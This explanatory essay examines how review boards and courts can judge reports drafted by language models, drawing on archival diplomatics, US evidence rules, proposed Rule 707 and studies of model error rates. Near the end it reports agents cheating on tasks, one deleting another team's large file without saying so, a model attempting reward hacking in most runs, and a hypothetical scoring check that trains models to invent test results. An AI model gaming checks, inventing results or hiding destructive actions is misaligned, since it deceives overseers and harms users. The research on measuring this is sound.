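The current phase of the project, InterPARES Trust AI, runs from 2021 to 2026 and had 101 partner organisations in 42 countries by May 2025. It mainly studies how archivists can use AI to manage and preserve records, so its advice needs some adapting for a report that a model drafted. *The responsible use of Artificial Intelligence in archives* (Feliciati and Duranti, 2025) describes a case study at the Bank of Canada's archives that identified two sorts of paradata. Technical paradata includes the training data and settings, the logs, the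 tool's version and the supplier's documentation. Organisational paradata includes the AI policy, project plans, staff training and assessments of the tool's impact.

They also separate explainable AI from accountable AI. Explaining how an algorithm works does not make anyone answerable for the result, but an identifiable person or organisation chose the tool and the data and can answer for those choices. Organisations should therefore document the whole process, from the choice of the tool to the outcome, rather than try to reconstruct it at the end. Deloitte described its use of ChatGPT for citations in a letter sent after a journalist had found the errors. If records had been made at the time, the department could have checked that account against them.

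For work that people and AI systems share, Duranti recommends recording when control passes from one to the other, and why. She adds that the relations between pieces of data matter more than the pieces alone. In the battery case, the board could not trace each claim to its file using only the final text and a list of the files the engineer uploaded. To find the 20 claims that had no data behind them, it would need a log linking each claim to a measurement.

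Cameron, Franks and colleagues note that paradata comes both from the people who design and introduce AI systems and from the systems themselves. Software can record which files it opened and when, but the company has to record why it chose that software and who approved the output. Nobody can keep a complete set of paradata, which would let a reader follow every action and decision. One researcher quoted by Cameron and colleagues calls that ideal "utopian". Paradata itself consists of records, so a careless or dishonest company can produce unreliable paradata.

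### Offices without settled procedures

Diplomatics works best on documents from stable offices. Mabillon could compare charters because royal scribes repeatedly used the same phrases and seals. The fifth article in Duranti's *Diplomatics* series assumes that documents are similar enough for scholars to conceive of one ideal form and examine them all against it. A company whose engineers use three different AI tools, with no rule about who checks the output, may not produce two reports in the same way. Delmas, in *Manifesto for a Contemporary Diplomatics*, grants that medieval archives and current records seem at first sight to have nothing in common. Duranti conceded in 1989 that the formality of the old bureaucracies had faded and that modern documents are often hard to analyze systematically.

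Archivists reply that the concepts are general even though the practices are not. Duranti separates general diplomatics, the body of concepts, from special diplomatics, which applies those concepts to a particular office's records after studying its rules and habits. She thinks that standard forms and increasingly uniform laws make modern offices easier to study in some ways. Duranti and MacNeil describe research that tested whether general premises about records, drawn from diplomatics and archival science, held for electronic systems. MacNeil recounts in *Providing Grounds for Trust II* that InterPARES then analysed electronic record systems in active use. MacNeil (2004) also sees value in combining diplomatics with other methods, which seems wise where an office has left few regular traces.

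The best argument for diplomatics is that it is useful even where no procedure exists, because it shows what a procedure should contain. Duranti (2004) treats its concepts as a basis for designing digital record systems. In 1995 she had already proposed that organisations define a form for each type of action, set out the steps for creating each record, and assign responsibility for it.

That argument helps reviewers who can set the rules. A board that licenses batteries can require applicants to link every claim to a measurement and to name the person who checked the wording. An editor who receives an unsolicited article can't require this, and has to find out what procedure, if any, the writer followed. Reviewers also need evidence that people did what the procedure required, since staff may fail to follow a written procedure, as happened at Deloitte.

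## Authentication in court

Judges usually see documents from people whose procedures they had no part in setting, as editors do with unsolicited articles. United States federal courts deal with this by requiring authentication under the Federal Rules of Evidence. Under Rule 901(a), a party that offers an item must produce enough evidence for a finding that the item is what the party says it is. The party does not have to prove that the contents are true.

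### A low bar

Under Rule 104(a), the judge decides most questions about whether evidence is admissible, and the party offering it must show that the necessary facts are more likely true than not. For authenticity, the judge applies the weaker standard in Rule 104(b) and asks only whether a reasonable jury could find the item genuine. If the item is admitted, the jury decides whether it is genuine.

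Suppose a battery of the approved design injures a customer, who sues the company and offers the 20-page test report as evidence. The judge thinks there is only a 40 per cent chance that the report came from the company, but that reasonable jurors could put the chance above half. The judge should let the jury see the report, but would keep it out if Rule 104(a) applied.

Courts set a low bar for authentication because admitting a document doesn't settle whether it is genuine. The other side can still cross-examine witnesses and argue that the document is a forgery. A higher bar would also make parties spend time proving the origin of documents that nobody doubts. A review board has no jury to make the final decision, so it should want more evidence before relying on a document than a judge needs to admit one.

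In May 2026 the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts changes to these rules, recommended amendments to both parts of Rule 104 for public comment. It did so partly because some courts had confused the two standards. Rule 104(a) would explicitly state the more-likely-than-not standard, which would apply unless another rule sets a different one. Rule 901(a) sets its own, so the standard for authenticity should not change.

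### Ways to authenticate a document

The simplest method is testimony from a witness with knowledge, under Rule 901(b)(1). The engineer who sent the battery report could look at the copy in court and confirm that it is the same report, without needing to know whether every figure in it is right.

Rule 901(b)(4) allows a party to authenticate a document by its distinctive characteristics, such as its contents, appearance and style, taken together with the circumstances. If the report gives serial numbers that only the company knew, that is some evidence that the company produced it. Style is weaker evidence now that a language model can imitate it.

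Under Rule 901(b)(9), a party can authenticate evidence by describing a process or system and showing that it produces an accurate result. This suits records that no person wrote, such as a temperature sensor's log. A witness would explain how the sensor and its software work and how engineers calibrated them.

A party can also use a certificate instead of a live witness. Rule 902(13) covers records that an electronic system generated, and Rule 902(14) covers data copied from a device or file. A qualified person signs a statement about the system or the copying, and the other side gets notice so that it can object. The certificate does not establish that the information is reliable. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules quotes the official note to Rule 902(13), which states that certification "does not preclude an objection that the information produced is unreliable".

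Certificates for copied data usually depend on hash values. A hash function turns the contents of a file into a short string of fixed length, called a hash value. SHA-256, a common hash function, gives 64 characters, and changing a single comma in the battery report would give a completely different string. If the company records the hash value when it sends the report, and an expert later gets the same value from the copy in court, the two files are almost certainly identical.

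A matching hash value is not evidence of who wrote the file or whether its contents were correct when the company first calculated the value. A mismatch can be harmless, for example if someone only converted the file to a newer format. The certificate should also name the hash function, because people can construct different files that share a value under older functions such as MD5.

### Chain of custody

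Chain of custody is the record of who has held an item, when, and what they did with it. The sensor log in the battery case might pass from the test rig to an engineer's laptop, then to a shared drive, and then to the board. If each person records the file's hash value when they receive it, the board can tell at which step somebody altered it. Ball (2026) points out in *Detecting Deep Fakes* that digital files also carry metadata about their origins and handling, which serves as a chain of custody inside the file.

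Courts often let the jury weigh a gap in the chain of custody, but a serious gap can keep an item out of evidence. FindLaw describes *Matter of M.S.*, in which New York's highest state court considered whether video clips had been authenticated. The original camera feed was unavailable, nobody had explained a significant part of the chain, and the party offering the clips did not produce the devices at trial. The court held that the clips had not been sufficiently authenticated. It warned against relying only on matching details, because a deepfake, a convincing fake made with AI, can include real people and places. The serial numbers in the battery report have the same weakness, since anyone with the company's files could have a model write a false report with genuine serial numbers.

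A chain of custody begins only once the item exists, so even a perfect chain for the final PDF would give the board no information about how the battery report was drafted.

### The model's output and the board's finding

Authentication depends on what a party says an item is, so the same words can be easy to authenticate under one description and hard under another. Suppose the battery company defends itself against the injured customer by offering the board's written decision, which says the evidence shows the pack is safe. It then emerges that a member of the board's staff pasted the test report into a language model and asked for an assessment, and that the sentence about the pack's safety came from the model's answer.

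| What a party says the sentence is | Evidence that would support this |
|---|---|
| The model's output | A log of the session, testimony from the staff member who ran it, or a saved copy with a matching hash value |
| Part of the board's official decision | The board's signature and seal, or a record of its vote |
| The board's considered finding | Minutes, notes or testimony showing that members examined the report and reached this conclusion |

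A complete session log would prove that the model wrote the sentence, but it would be no evidence that the board had thought about it. A signature and seal would make the decision easy to authenticate, and if the board is a public body, Rule 902(1) may allow the decision to be admitted without a witness. But the members could have signed it without reading it, just as the company's head of testing could have done with the report.

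The company wants the jury to believe that independent experts examined the pack, so it needs the sentence to be the board's considered finding. It would be one if the minutes showed that the members traced ten claims to the sensor logs and argued about the vibration test before adopting the sentence, even though a model composed every word. If the minutes record only a vote, the company has authenticated a decision but has little evidence that the members considered it.

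Likewise, an engineer's testimony is enough to show that the test report is the one the company sent. To show that the figures in it are the engineers' measurements, the company would have to link each figure to a log, which it could not do for the 20 claims that had no data. A reviewer who receives a provenance record should therefore ask which description of the document the record supports.

### The dispute over Rule 901(b)(9)

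Edward Imwinkelried, a law professor, has called for repealing Rule 901(b)(9). He argues that the rule concerns a system that can generate items, whereas the other methods listed in Rule 901(b) authenticate a particular item. He thinks judges should not use the low standard for authenticity to assess whether such a system works. Daniel Capra, a law professor and the advisory committee's Reporter, agreed that the rule confuses authenticity with reliability. He still advised against repeal because courts may need the rule for simple machines such as electric scales and blood pressure monitors.

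*On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*, a 2026 essay in the online edition of the Texas Law Review, found only 19 federal opinions issued between January 2020 and April 2026 that discussed authentication under the rule. The party offering the evidence had relied on the rule in only two of them. Thirteen also mentioned a witness with knowledge, which suggests that parties would have an alternative if the rule disappeared. Nearly all the cases involved computers, phones, GPS units and similar devices, and none involved scales. However, the search covered only written opinions on two commercial databases, and parties are unlikely to litigate evidence as simple as a printout from a bathroom scale.

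Several courts have confused authenticity with reliability. In a Louisiana case involving Google Earth screenshots of a roof, the court followed an earlier opinion from the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, that a party would have to establish Google Earth's "reliability and accuracy". Showing that the pictures came from Google Earth should have been enough to authenticate them. In 2025 a federal court in New York refused to give blanket approval to spreadsheets of messages from an encrypted platform. AI had allegedly helped to decrypt and organise the messages. One reason for the refusal was that the government's certificate did nothing to establish the "origins or reliability" of the information. Capra later commented that the court had arguably treated a question of reliability as one of authenticity.

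The essay recommends keeping Rule 901(b)(9) for now, even though the rule's reference to accuracy is in the wrong place. Proposed Rule 707 would impose reliability tests on AI evidence offered without an expert, but it would not cover records produced by ordinary software. For some of those records, Rule 901(b)(9) may be the only check on accuracy.

Confusing authenticity with accuracy does little harm when the system only makes copies. An extract from a phone is authentic only if the software reproduced the phone's contents accurately, so evidence of accuracy is also evidence of authenticity. But when a system composes text, a saved answer can be authentic, in that it is exactly what the model wrote, and still be wrong about the vibration test. A board that is told "the system was working properly" should find out whether the system was copying or composing.

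### The draft rule on deepfakes

The rules leave it to people to decide what is genuine. Legal Theory Blog's *Wang, Cerrone & Sevier on the Authentication Illusion* (2026) reports that three legal scholars have pointed out that this assumes people can distinguish real from synthetic media well enough for the process to work. *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a lawyer for OpenAI, which makes such media, told the advisory committee in October 2026 that she did not expect there would ever be a scientific method for detecting AI images.

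The committee has drafted a new Rule 901(c) for such cases, which would shift the burden in two steps:

1. A party who says that generative AI fabricated an item must produce enough evidence for a reasonable person to find that it did. A bare accusation would not be enough.
2. If that party succeeds, the party offering the item must persuade the judge that it is more likely than not authentic.

In the earlier example, the judge who put the chance at 40 per cent would now exclude the report if the company had first produced real evidence of fabrication. The committee's draft note adds that testimony from a witness with knowledge would not ordinarily meet the higher standard, because a good fake can fool an honest witness.

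The first step is meant to discourage lawyers from exploiting general anxiety about AI. Commentators use the term "liar's dividend" for the benefit that dishonest people get when the public believes anything could be fake. The draft note cites a 2019 appeal in which the court upheld the exclusion of a demonstration of how easily someone can fake a text message, because nothing connected the demonstration to the messages in that case. Reviewers can apply the same principle to documents, since the fact that a model could have written one is hardly evidence that it did.

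Capra has proposed eight kinds of fact that could support a challenge. By Brinsa's count, at most two concern what a person can see or hear in the item. The others include missing metadata, inconsistent timestamps, gaps in the chain of custody, and known use of generative AI tools by the party offering the item. That last fact should count for little on its own. If 90 per cent of companies with genuine logs and 95 per cent of companies with fabricated logs use such tools, the likelihood ratio is about 1.06, or a quarter of a deciban.

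Draft Rule 901(c) would apply to only some documents with AI involvement. Grossman and Grimm (2025), in *Judicial Approaches to Acknowledged and Unacknowledged AI-Generated Evidence*, distinguish evidence that a party openly presents as AI-generated from evidence whose AI origin is hidden or disputed. The battery report is authentic if the company admits that a model drafted it, however many errors it contains. But if a model had invented the sensor log and the company offered it as real, the customer could challenge it under the draft rule. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2024) considered an earlier version aimed at audio and video, but the current definition of generative AI also covers text.

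The draft has no legal force. In May 2026 the committee decided an amendment was not warranted for now because courts had reported so few cases. Only 15 of the 931 federal judges who answered a survey had faced a deepfake challenge, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026). That count excludes fakes that nobody noticed. Brinsa describes a Texas case in which an informant's fabricated recordings led to an indictment, though nobody has established that AI produced them. The committee learned of the case only because a judge mentioned it in a survey response. The committee took up the draft again at its October meeting but had not approved it, and Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the AI evidence project.

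### The English presumption

Criminal courts in England and Wales presume that computers producing evidence "were operating correctly at the material time" (Mason, 2025, *The use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings*). The party challenging the evidence can rebut this presumption with evidence of a fault. Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 had required the party offering a computer record to show that the computer was working properly, but Parliament repealed it in 1999.

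The Post Office scandal exposed the danger of this approach. Courts wrongly convicted hundreds of sub-postmasters, who ran local branches, after faults in the Horizon accounting system produced false shortfalls. To rebut the presumption, the defendants needed evidence about software that the Post Office and its supplier controlled. A review board would face a similar problem if it presumed that the battery company's drafting tool had worked, because the company holds the logs.

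The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) asked for views on changing the law, with a deadline of 15 April 2025. In 2026 the ministry's web page listed the call for evidence as closed but still showed no outcome. The *Probable Futures submission in response to call for evidence* argues that both the 1984 provision and the presumption are out of date, partly because people in the justice system now use generative AI to write witness statements and crime reports.

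Generative AI creates a further difficulty for the presumption. An accounting program that reports a false shortfall has malfunctioned, but a language model may be running exactly as its developers built it when it invents a book. A court could therefore be certain that the model was operating correctly and still have no reason to believe that the book exists.

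## Hearsay reasoning and statements made by machines

A court that knows a model was operating correctly still has to decide whether to believe what the model wrote. Courts have long faced a similar question about statements by people who are not in court to be questioned, and they handle it mainly through the rule against hearsay. Federal Rule of Evidence 801 defines hearsay as a statement that a person, called the declarant, made outside the current trial or hearing and that a party offers to prove the truth of what it asserts. Rule 802 makes hearsay inadmissible unless an exception applies.

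Suppose an engineer at the battery company told a colleague that a cell had reached 61 degrees. The remark is hearsay if the colleague repeats it in court to prove the temperature, but not if the injured customer offers it only to prove that the colleague knew of a possible problem, because the colleague heard it whether or not the figure was right.

### Tribe's triangle

Courts distrust hearsay because nobody can cross-examine the declarant, the person who made the statement. She may have seen the event wrongly (faulty perception), remembered it wrongly (faulty memory), described it unclearly (ambiguity) or lied about it (insincerity). In 1974 the law professor Laurence Tribe arranged these four dangers along two sides of a triangle, with the statement at the bottom left corner, the declarant's belief at the top and the fact at the bottom right. A listener goes up the left side to infer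 the belief from the statement, then down the right side to infer the fact from the belief. Temple Law School's *Hearsay* places ambiguity and insincerity on the left side, and faulty perception and memory on the right.

In the engineer's case, the left side covers whether she meant the cell or its casing, and whether she said what she believed. The right side covers whether she read the correct sensor and remembered the figure. One failure is enough to make the statement misleading. If each of these four dangers independently affected one statement in 20, about 19 per cent of statements would have at least one.

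### Why machine output usually falls outside the rule

Under Rule 801, only a person can be a declarant, so a sensor log or a language model's answer is usually not hearsay. But a person's statement can still be hearsay after it passes through a machine. If an engineer types "61 degrees" into a database, the printout contains the engineer's statement. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules gives a practical reason to think the rule does not apply to AI output: the remedy for hearsay is cross-examination, and nobody can cross-examine an AI process.

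In an article abstract carried by Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law’s AI Problem* (2026), Vanderbilt University law professor Jeffrey Bellin points out that no rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded that the defendant was the perpetrator. The hearsay rule would generally exclude the same testimony if the conclusion had come from a neighbour. Bellin proposes widening the definition of hearsay to include statements by AI, so that courts could use the existing exceptions to separate good AI evidence from bad.

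Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, proposed safeguards designed for machines in *Machine Testimony* (2017). She argues that some machine output, like human testimony, is only as credible as its source. Human and machine errors, which she calls "black box dangers", can make the output false by design, poorly expressed or analytically unsound. Courts have treated such output as hearsay, as physical evidence or as part of a human expert's method, but Roth thinks none of these approaches gives jurors enough information to judge the machine's credibility. In a later chapter, *Principles to Govern Regulation of Digital and Machine Evidence*, she adds that algorithmic tools may seem more reliable than they are because they look objective and people overlook the sources of error.

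### The four dangers in a language model

Each of the hearsay dangers has a rough counterpart in a language model:

| Danger | In an engineer | In a language model | What would help the board detect it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty perception | She reads the wrong sensor | It receives the wrong file, or misreads a table in a scanned page | A list of the files it received |
| Faulty memory | She recalls 61 degrees when the reading was 71 | It has no source for a figure or reference, and supplies a likely one | A link from each claim to its source |
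| Ambiguity | By "passed" she means only that nothing caught fire | It writes "passed" without applying any stated limit | The pass criterion for each test |
| Insincerity | She leaves out a failure to protect a sale | Its instructions or training favour a pleasing report over an accurate one | The instructions, and tests of how often it reports bad results |

Insincerity is the hearsay risk that applies least clearly to models, because people disagree about whether a model has beliefs to misreport. Reviewers can leave that question open and need only ask whether anything besides the evidence influenced the wording.

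The 20 claims in the battery report that had no data behind them are missing the right side of the triangle. An engineer who misremembers a temperature at least saw a reading, but for these claims nobody gave the model an observation to misread or garble.

### What business records have to show

The exceptions to the hearsay rule describe when courts will accept a statement without hearing from the person who made it. A reviewer can read them as lists of facts about a statement's origin that substitute for cross-examination. The most useful for a test report is Rule 803(6), on business records. Somebody must have made the record at or near the time of the event, using information from a person with knowledge. The business must have kept the record as part of a regular activity, and making such records must be its regular practice. A witness or certificate must establish all this. The other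 side can still keep the record out by showing that its source or preparation suggests it is untrustworthy.

A source with knowledge makes errors of perception less likely, and prompt recording makes errors of memory less likely. Routine helps because people who fill in the same form every day and depend on it for their work tend to use its terms consistently and notice mistakes. The last condition mainly concerns motives to mislead.

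The battery company's sensor log would probably meet these conditions. The report is harder to classify because its 80 claims based on measurements have a source with knowledge, but the other 20 do not. Timeliness applies more to the model's inputs than to its draft. Giving the model the original log three weeks after the test does no harm, but an engineer who describes the test to it from memory may have forgotten a good deal. Routine is reassuring only if someone would discover the errors. A company could produce invented references every week, in the same format, without anyone looking them up.

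Under Rule 803(6), the opponent must show that a record is untrustworthy. This is fairer in a lawsuit, where each side can demand documents from the other, than before a review board that sees only what the company sends. The board therefore has good reason to require the company to show that its records are trustworthy.

### Documents written with a purpose in view

*Palmer v. Hoffman* (1943) arose from a railway crossing accident that injured Hoffman and killed his wife. Two days later, the train's driver described the accident to a railway official in an interview. He died before the trial, and the railway offered his account as a business record. The Supreme Court held that it did not qualify, even if the railway took such statements routinely, because their "primary utility is in litigating, not in railroading". Otherwise, any company could get its own version of an accident into evidence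 by routinely recording such statements.

The battery company's engineers need the sensor log to design the pack, but the company wrote the 20-page report to persuade the licensing board. The board therefore has reason to prefer the log wherever the two overlap, and to ask about tests that the report leaves out. The report may still be accurate, and the board can hardly refuse to read what applicants write.

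Training can give a language model a purpose that shapes a document even when the user has no stake in the result. Suppose that, during training, an automatic check gives a draft report one point for every section with a test result, and does not distinguish real results from invented ones. A draft with "no data available" in a section then scores lower than a draft with an invented pass, and training on those scores makes the model more likely to invent results.

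In *Palmer*, the judges could see the motive because there had been an accident and a lawsuit was likely. Pressure from training is harder to see because it affects everything the model writes, including documents that nobody expects to dispute. A reviewer usually cannot inspect a developer's checks, but a company can give its drafting tool incomplete records, count how often it leaves the gaps unfilled, and report the result to the board.

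### Summaries of other documents

Rule 805 admits hearsay within hearsay only if each layer satisfies the rules. Suppose a technician at the cell supplier tells her manager that none of the cells swelled. The manager puts this in a report, and the battery company's model summarises it as "the supplier found no swelling". The technician's remark and the manager's report are two layers of hearsay. Under the current rules the model does not add a third, because it is not a person, but it does add another chance of error. If each of the three steps is right 95 per cent of the time, and any mistake makes the final sentence false, the sentence is right about 86 per cent of the time.

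The summary doesn't show how many steps the claim passed through. It may also leave out a caveat that the manager included, such as that the technician had opened only 12 cells. The board needs to trace the claim back to the technician and ask what the person or model at each step had to work from. Confirming that the supplier's report exists would not be enough, because a real source may not support the claim, as with Deloitte's citation of Terry Carney.

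Rule 1006 lets a party use a summary to prove the content of records too bulky for the court to examine conveniently, but the party must make the originals or copies available to the other side. A board can likewise ask for the source documents whenever a model has summarized other people's work.

### Signing a draft that a model wrote

Under Rule 801(d)(2)(B), a statement is not hearsay if a party offers it against an opponent who has adopted it as true. By signing the report, the battery company's head of testing would normally adopt its statements on the company's behalf, whether a person or an AI wrote them. If one of those statements is that two packs vented gas, the injured customer can use it against the company. The company cannot use the same rule to offer the report's statement that the pack is safe.

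The rule allows an adopted statement to be used only against the party that adopted it, because that party can hardly complain that it had no chance to cross-examine itself. The rule does not depend on assuming that adopted statements are accurate.

People often give extra weight to an admission that harms the person making it. They assume, for example, that a company would have removed a sentence admitting it vented gas if the sentence were false. That makes sense only if somebody at the company read the draft. If nobody did, the reliability of damaging and flattering sentences alike depends on the material the model had to work from.

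A person who adopts a model's work may also have to defend it in public. CBS News' *Use of AI backfires on an expert witness at trial* reported on a witness in a multimillion-dollar lawsuit who used ChatGPT to help create his report.

### Proposed Rule 707

The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules tried to close the gap that Bellin describes by treating AI output like expert testimony. Under Rule 702, a party that calls an expert must show that it is more likely than not that the testimony:

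- will help the judge or jury;
- rests on sufficient facts or data;
- is the product of reliable principles and methods;
- reflects a reliable application of those methods to the case.

Lawyers often call this the Daubert standard, after a 1993 case in which the Supreme Court told judges to keep unreliable science away from juries. Courts already apply it to experts who use AI. The agenda book for the May meeting of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) includes an account of *Jackson v. Nuvasive*, a patent case in Delaware. The defendant's damages expert had relied on two tools that score patents. He could not explain how the first calculated its scores. He understood the second but had given all its input factors equal weight without a reason. The court excluded his testimony.

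An expert who relies on a tool has to meet this standard, but a party might avoid it by offering the tool's output without an expert. The first version of Rule 707 would have applied the four requirements to "machine-generated evidence" that would count as expert testimony if a witness gave it. It exempted the output of simple scientific instruments, such as thermometers and scales. In the battery case, the rule could have covered a model's conclusion that the pack is safe, but not a plain temperature reading.

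According to a timeline from the law firm Proskauer, the committee voted 8 to 1 in May 2025 to publish the rule for comment, with the Department of Justice voting against. The comment period ran from August 2025 to February 2026. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules counted 59 written comments by the deadline. Three supported the rule without reservation, 27 supported it with changes, and 27 opposed it.

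Supporters thought the gap was already causing harm. The American College of Trial Lawyers endorsed the rule in its *Presentation with Hank D. Fellows Jr. on Proposed FRE 707* because AI output often serves the same purpose as expert testimony. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association said that parties were already offering AI output without experts, especially in criminal cases. Nicole Owens, a federal public defender, told the committee at its May meeting that her colleagues were seeing such evidence. She was more concerned about AI tools that look for patterns in a phone's contents than about software that only copies them.

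The Department of Justice replied that the problem had not yet appeared in court, and that judges could deal with it under existing rules. Many other critics objected to the wording. Proskauer reports that the American Association for Justice feared that "machine-generated" would cover location data and surveillance footage, which courts admit routinely. Others worried about the cost of technical experts for poorer litigants. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) applauded the rule's goals but argued that it would probably encourage unreliable evidence. Some comments made the related point that the rule would let parties offer AI evidence without an expert.

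Written testimony for a January 2026 hearing of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules urged the committee to define standards for machines instead of making readers translate "the vocabulary of human expert witnesses". Daniel Capra, the committee's Reporter, rejected this because courts would then hold the same tool to one standard when an expert relied on it and another when a party offered its output alone. His objection is strong, and *Jackson* suggests that judges can apply the existing standard to software.

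On 7 May 2026 the committee considered three redrafts and preferred the middle one. It replaces "machine-generated evidence" with "artificial intelligence", drops the exception for simple instruments and writes out the four requirements. A party would ordinarily have to provide an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence, but in exceptional circumstances the judge could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests. The party would also have to give the other side reasonable notice. The rule would not apply to facts so well established that a court can accept them without proof, such as distances on Google Maps. The other two redrafts would have required an expert in every case, and one would have required the expert at trial.

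These changes were large enough to require a second round of public comment. The advisory committee unanimously decided to discuss the redraft at a small conference in the autumn instead. Proskauer writes that the Standing Committee, which oversees the advisory committee, sent the rule back for revision and further study at its 3 and 4 June meeting. The advisory committee had not asked for approval, so its plan did not change.

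Lexvisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026) gave the date of the conference as 15 October. Lawyers for Civil Justice, an advocacy group, asked the committee in LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* to consider whether anyone could meaningfully test admitted AI evidence at trial without an expert to cross-examine. By early December the conference had not led to a new rule, and Law360 describes the project as slowly moving towards being shelved. Bellin goes further, writing in an abstract that the proposal "did not survive its public comment period", which is true of the published version. The redraft could still return, but the committee's chair noted in May that even an AI rule published that summer could not take effect before December 2028, and another year's delay would move the earliest date to 2029.

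Reviewers can use the redraft's explanatory note whether or not the rule is adopted. Under the note, judges should consider whether the system's data suit the case, whether anyone has validated the system in similar circumstances, and whether independent evaluators have access to it. Judges should also find out what records the system keeps and whether someone else could reproduce the output. If nobody can explain how the system reached a result, studies that show a low error rate may make up for it.

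### Where the comparison with a witness fails

A judge must either admit a document or exclude it, but a reviewer can give it any amount of weight. Suppose an engineer's note that the pack passed has a likelihood ratio of 49 if she wrote it during the test, and 12 if she wrote it from memory a week later. A court might exclude the later note because she did not write it near the time of the test. But a board that started with even odds should be 92 per cent sure that the pack passed after reading the later note. If the board treated the conditions for business records as strict requirements, it would lose that evidence.

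Courts also exclude evidence for reasons that have little to do with accuracy. Sevier notes in *Testing Tribe's Triangle* that policymakers have sometimes seen the hearsay rule as a way to reach correct decisions and sometimes as a matter of procedural justice. A person on trial may deserve the chance to question an accuser even when the accusation is probably true. An editor deciding whether to trust a footnote has no duty to provide that chance.

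The largest difference between a machine's statement and a person's is that people can run a model again. In *Matter of Weber*, a New York dispute over a trust, an expert had checked his damages calculation with Microsoft Copilot but could not recall what he had typed or say which sources it used. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules describes how the court tried Copilot and got a different value each time from the same prompt. The court found no evidence that the tool was reliable.

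Getting the same answer each time would not have shown that the answer was right, because a model with no record of the vibration test could write "passed" every time. Changing the evidence and seeing whether the answer changes is more informative. The battery company could give its tool the records of 100 packs known to have passed and 100 known to have failed. If the tool wrote "passed" for 98 of the first group and 2 of the second, the company would estimate the likelihood ratio at 49. The estimate would be rough, since 2 errors in 100 are compatible with a true error rate of about 0.2 to 7 per cent. Even so, a lawyer could not run such a test on a human witness, who would remember the earlier questions.

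Welton (2024) argues that judges who call confronting a machine impossible or impractical can be answered by working out how people could do it. The main obstacle is access, because a fair test needs the same model version, instructions, settings and files, and the company may no longer have them by the time a reviewer asks.

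## Which tool was used, and with what inputs

A company can record the model version, instructions and files used to produce a report, or it can disclose only a product name, such as ChatGPT or Gemini. The name is somewhat useful to a reviewer because models differ greatly in how often they make things up. It is more useful the more closely the document resembles tasks on which someone has tested that model.

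### Error rates by model

In *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) removed one reference from each of 69 published biomedical passages and asked the models to supply it. The models had no web search and had to rely on their training. The researchers counted a reference as invented if its title matched no paper in any of four bibliographic indexes. By that measure, 55.4 per cent of the 24,518 responses contained an invented reference. The rate ranged from 10.2 per cent for Claude Opus 4.8 to 98.4 per cent for Ministral 3B, a small model from Mistral. Among the five models released in 2026, it was 35.3 per cent.

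Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest rate of invented references partly because it declined to give a reference 52.1 per cent of the time. Of the references it did give, 21.3 per cent were invented. Declining is useful in a draft because it leaves a gap that a reviewer can see, unlike an invented reference.

A reference can also name a real paper but get the details wrong. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each gave a real paper with a working identifier in about 77 per cent of responses. Opus listed the authors correctly in 78.7 per cent of those, and Sonnet in 28.7 per cent. The usual mistake was to keep the real first author and invent the others.

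Authors fail to catch many invented references. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) audited 111 million references in 2.5 million scientific papers and conservatively estimated that there were 146,932 invented citations in 2025.

Models also differ in how often they cheat, meaning that they satisfy a check without properly doing the work. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, measures this for 20 models working as agents, which carry out tasks in many steps using tools such as a file system or a browser. The score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the scenarios cover 11 environments and that Gray Swan ran each variant five times. In one example, an agent asked to free up space in a shared cache deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another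 team was using, and finished without reporting the deletion.

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
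| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The three Google models in the table range from 8.0 to 62.8 per cent, and Claude Opus improved from 14.1 to 4.1 per cent between versions 5 and 5.5. If a disclosure names only "Gemini" or "Claude", reviewers can't tell which of these figures applies. Even with full model names, they can't rank the models exactly, because the confidence interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2 to 7.8 per cent. Gray Swan sells private evaluations to AI developers, though it says it funds its public tests itself under a written conflict-of-interest policy.

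### Why a good score may not carry over

Claude Opus 4.6 was the most accurate model in the reference test, with every field correct in 54.6 per cent of its responses. But *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reports that the same model tried to cheat in about 80 per cent of attempts when METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, ran it on tasks from an early version of a test called MirrorCode. A reviewer could not have predicted either result from the other.

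Rankings can also reverse from one test to another. Faisal notes that the newest Gemini models were among the strongest in a Gray Swan test of resistance to instructions hidden in the material an agent reads. If the battery company's tool reads documents from outside suppliers, the board might care more about this resistance than about the cheating score.

Testers also count different things. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) counts an action as cheating if it goes outside the permitted scope or breaks an explicit rule. An AI monitor counts the cases and can miss some, so the institute treats its rates as lower bounds. Those percentages aren't directly comparable with Gray Swan's.

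### What to disclose besides the name

The tool's full version and the date of use narrow down its error rate but don't determine it exactly. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) re-analysed an experiment in which models chose between two descriptions of the same item. GPT-3.5 chose the film description that came first 11 per cent of the time in one run and 49 per cent in another on the same day.

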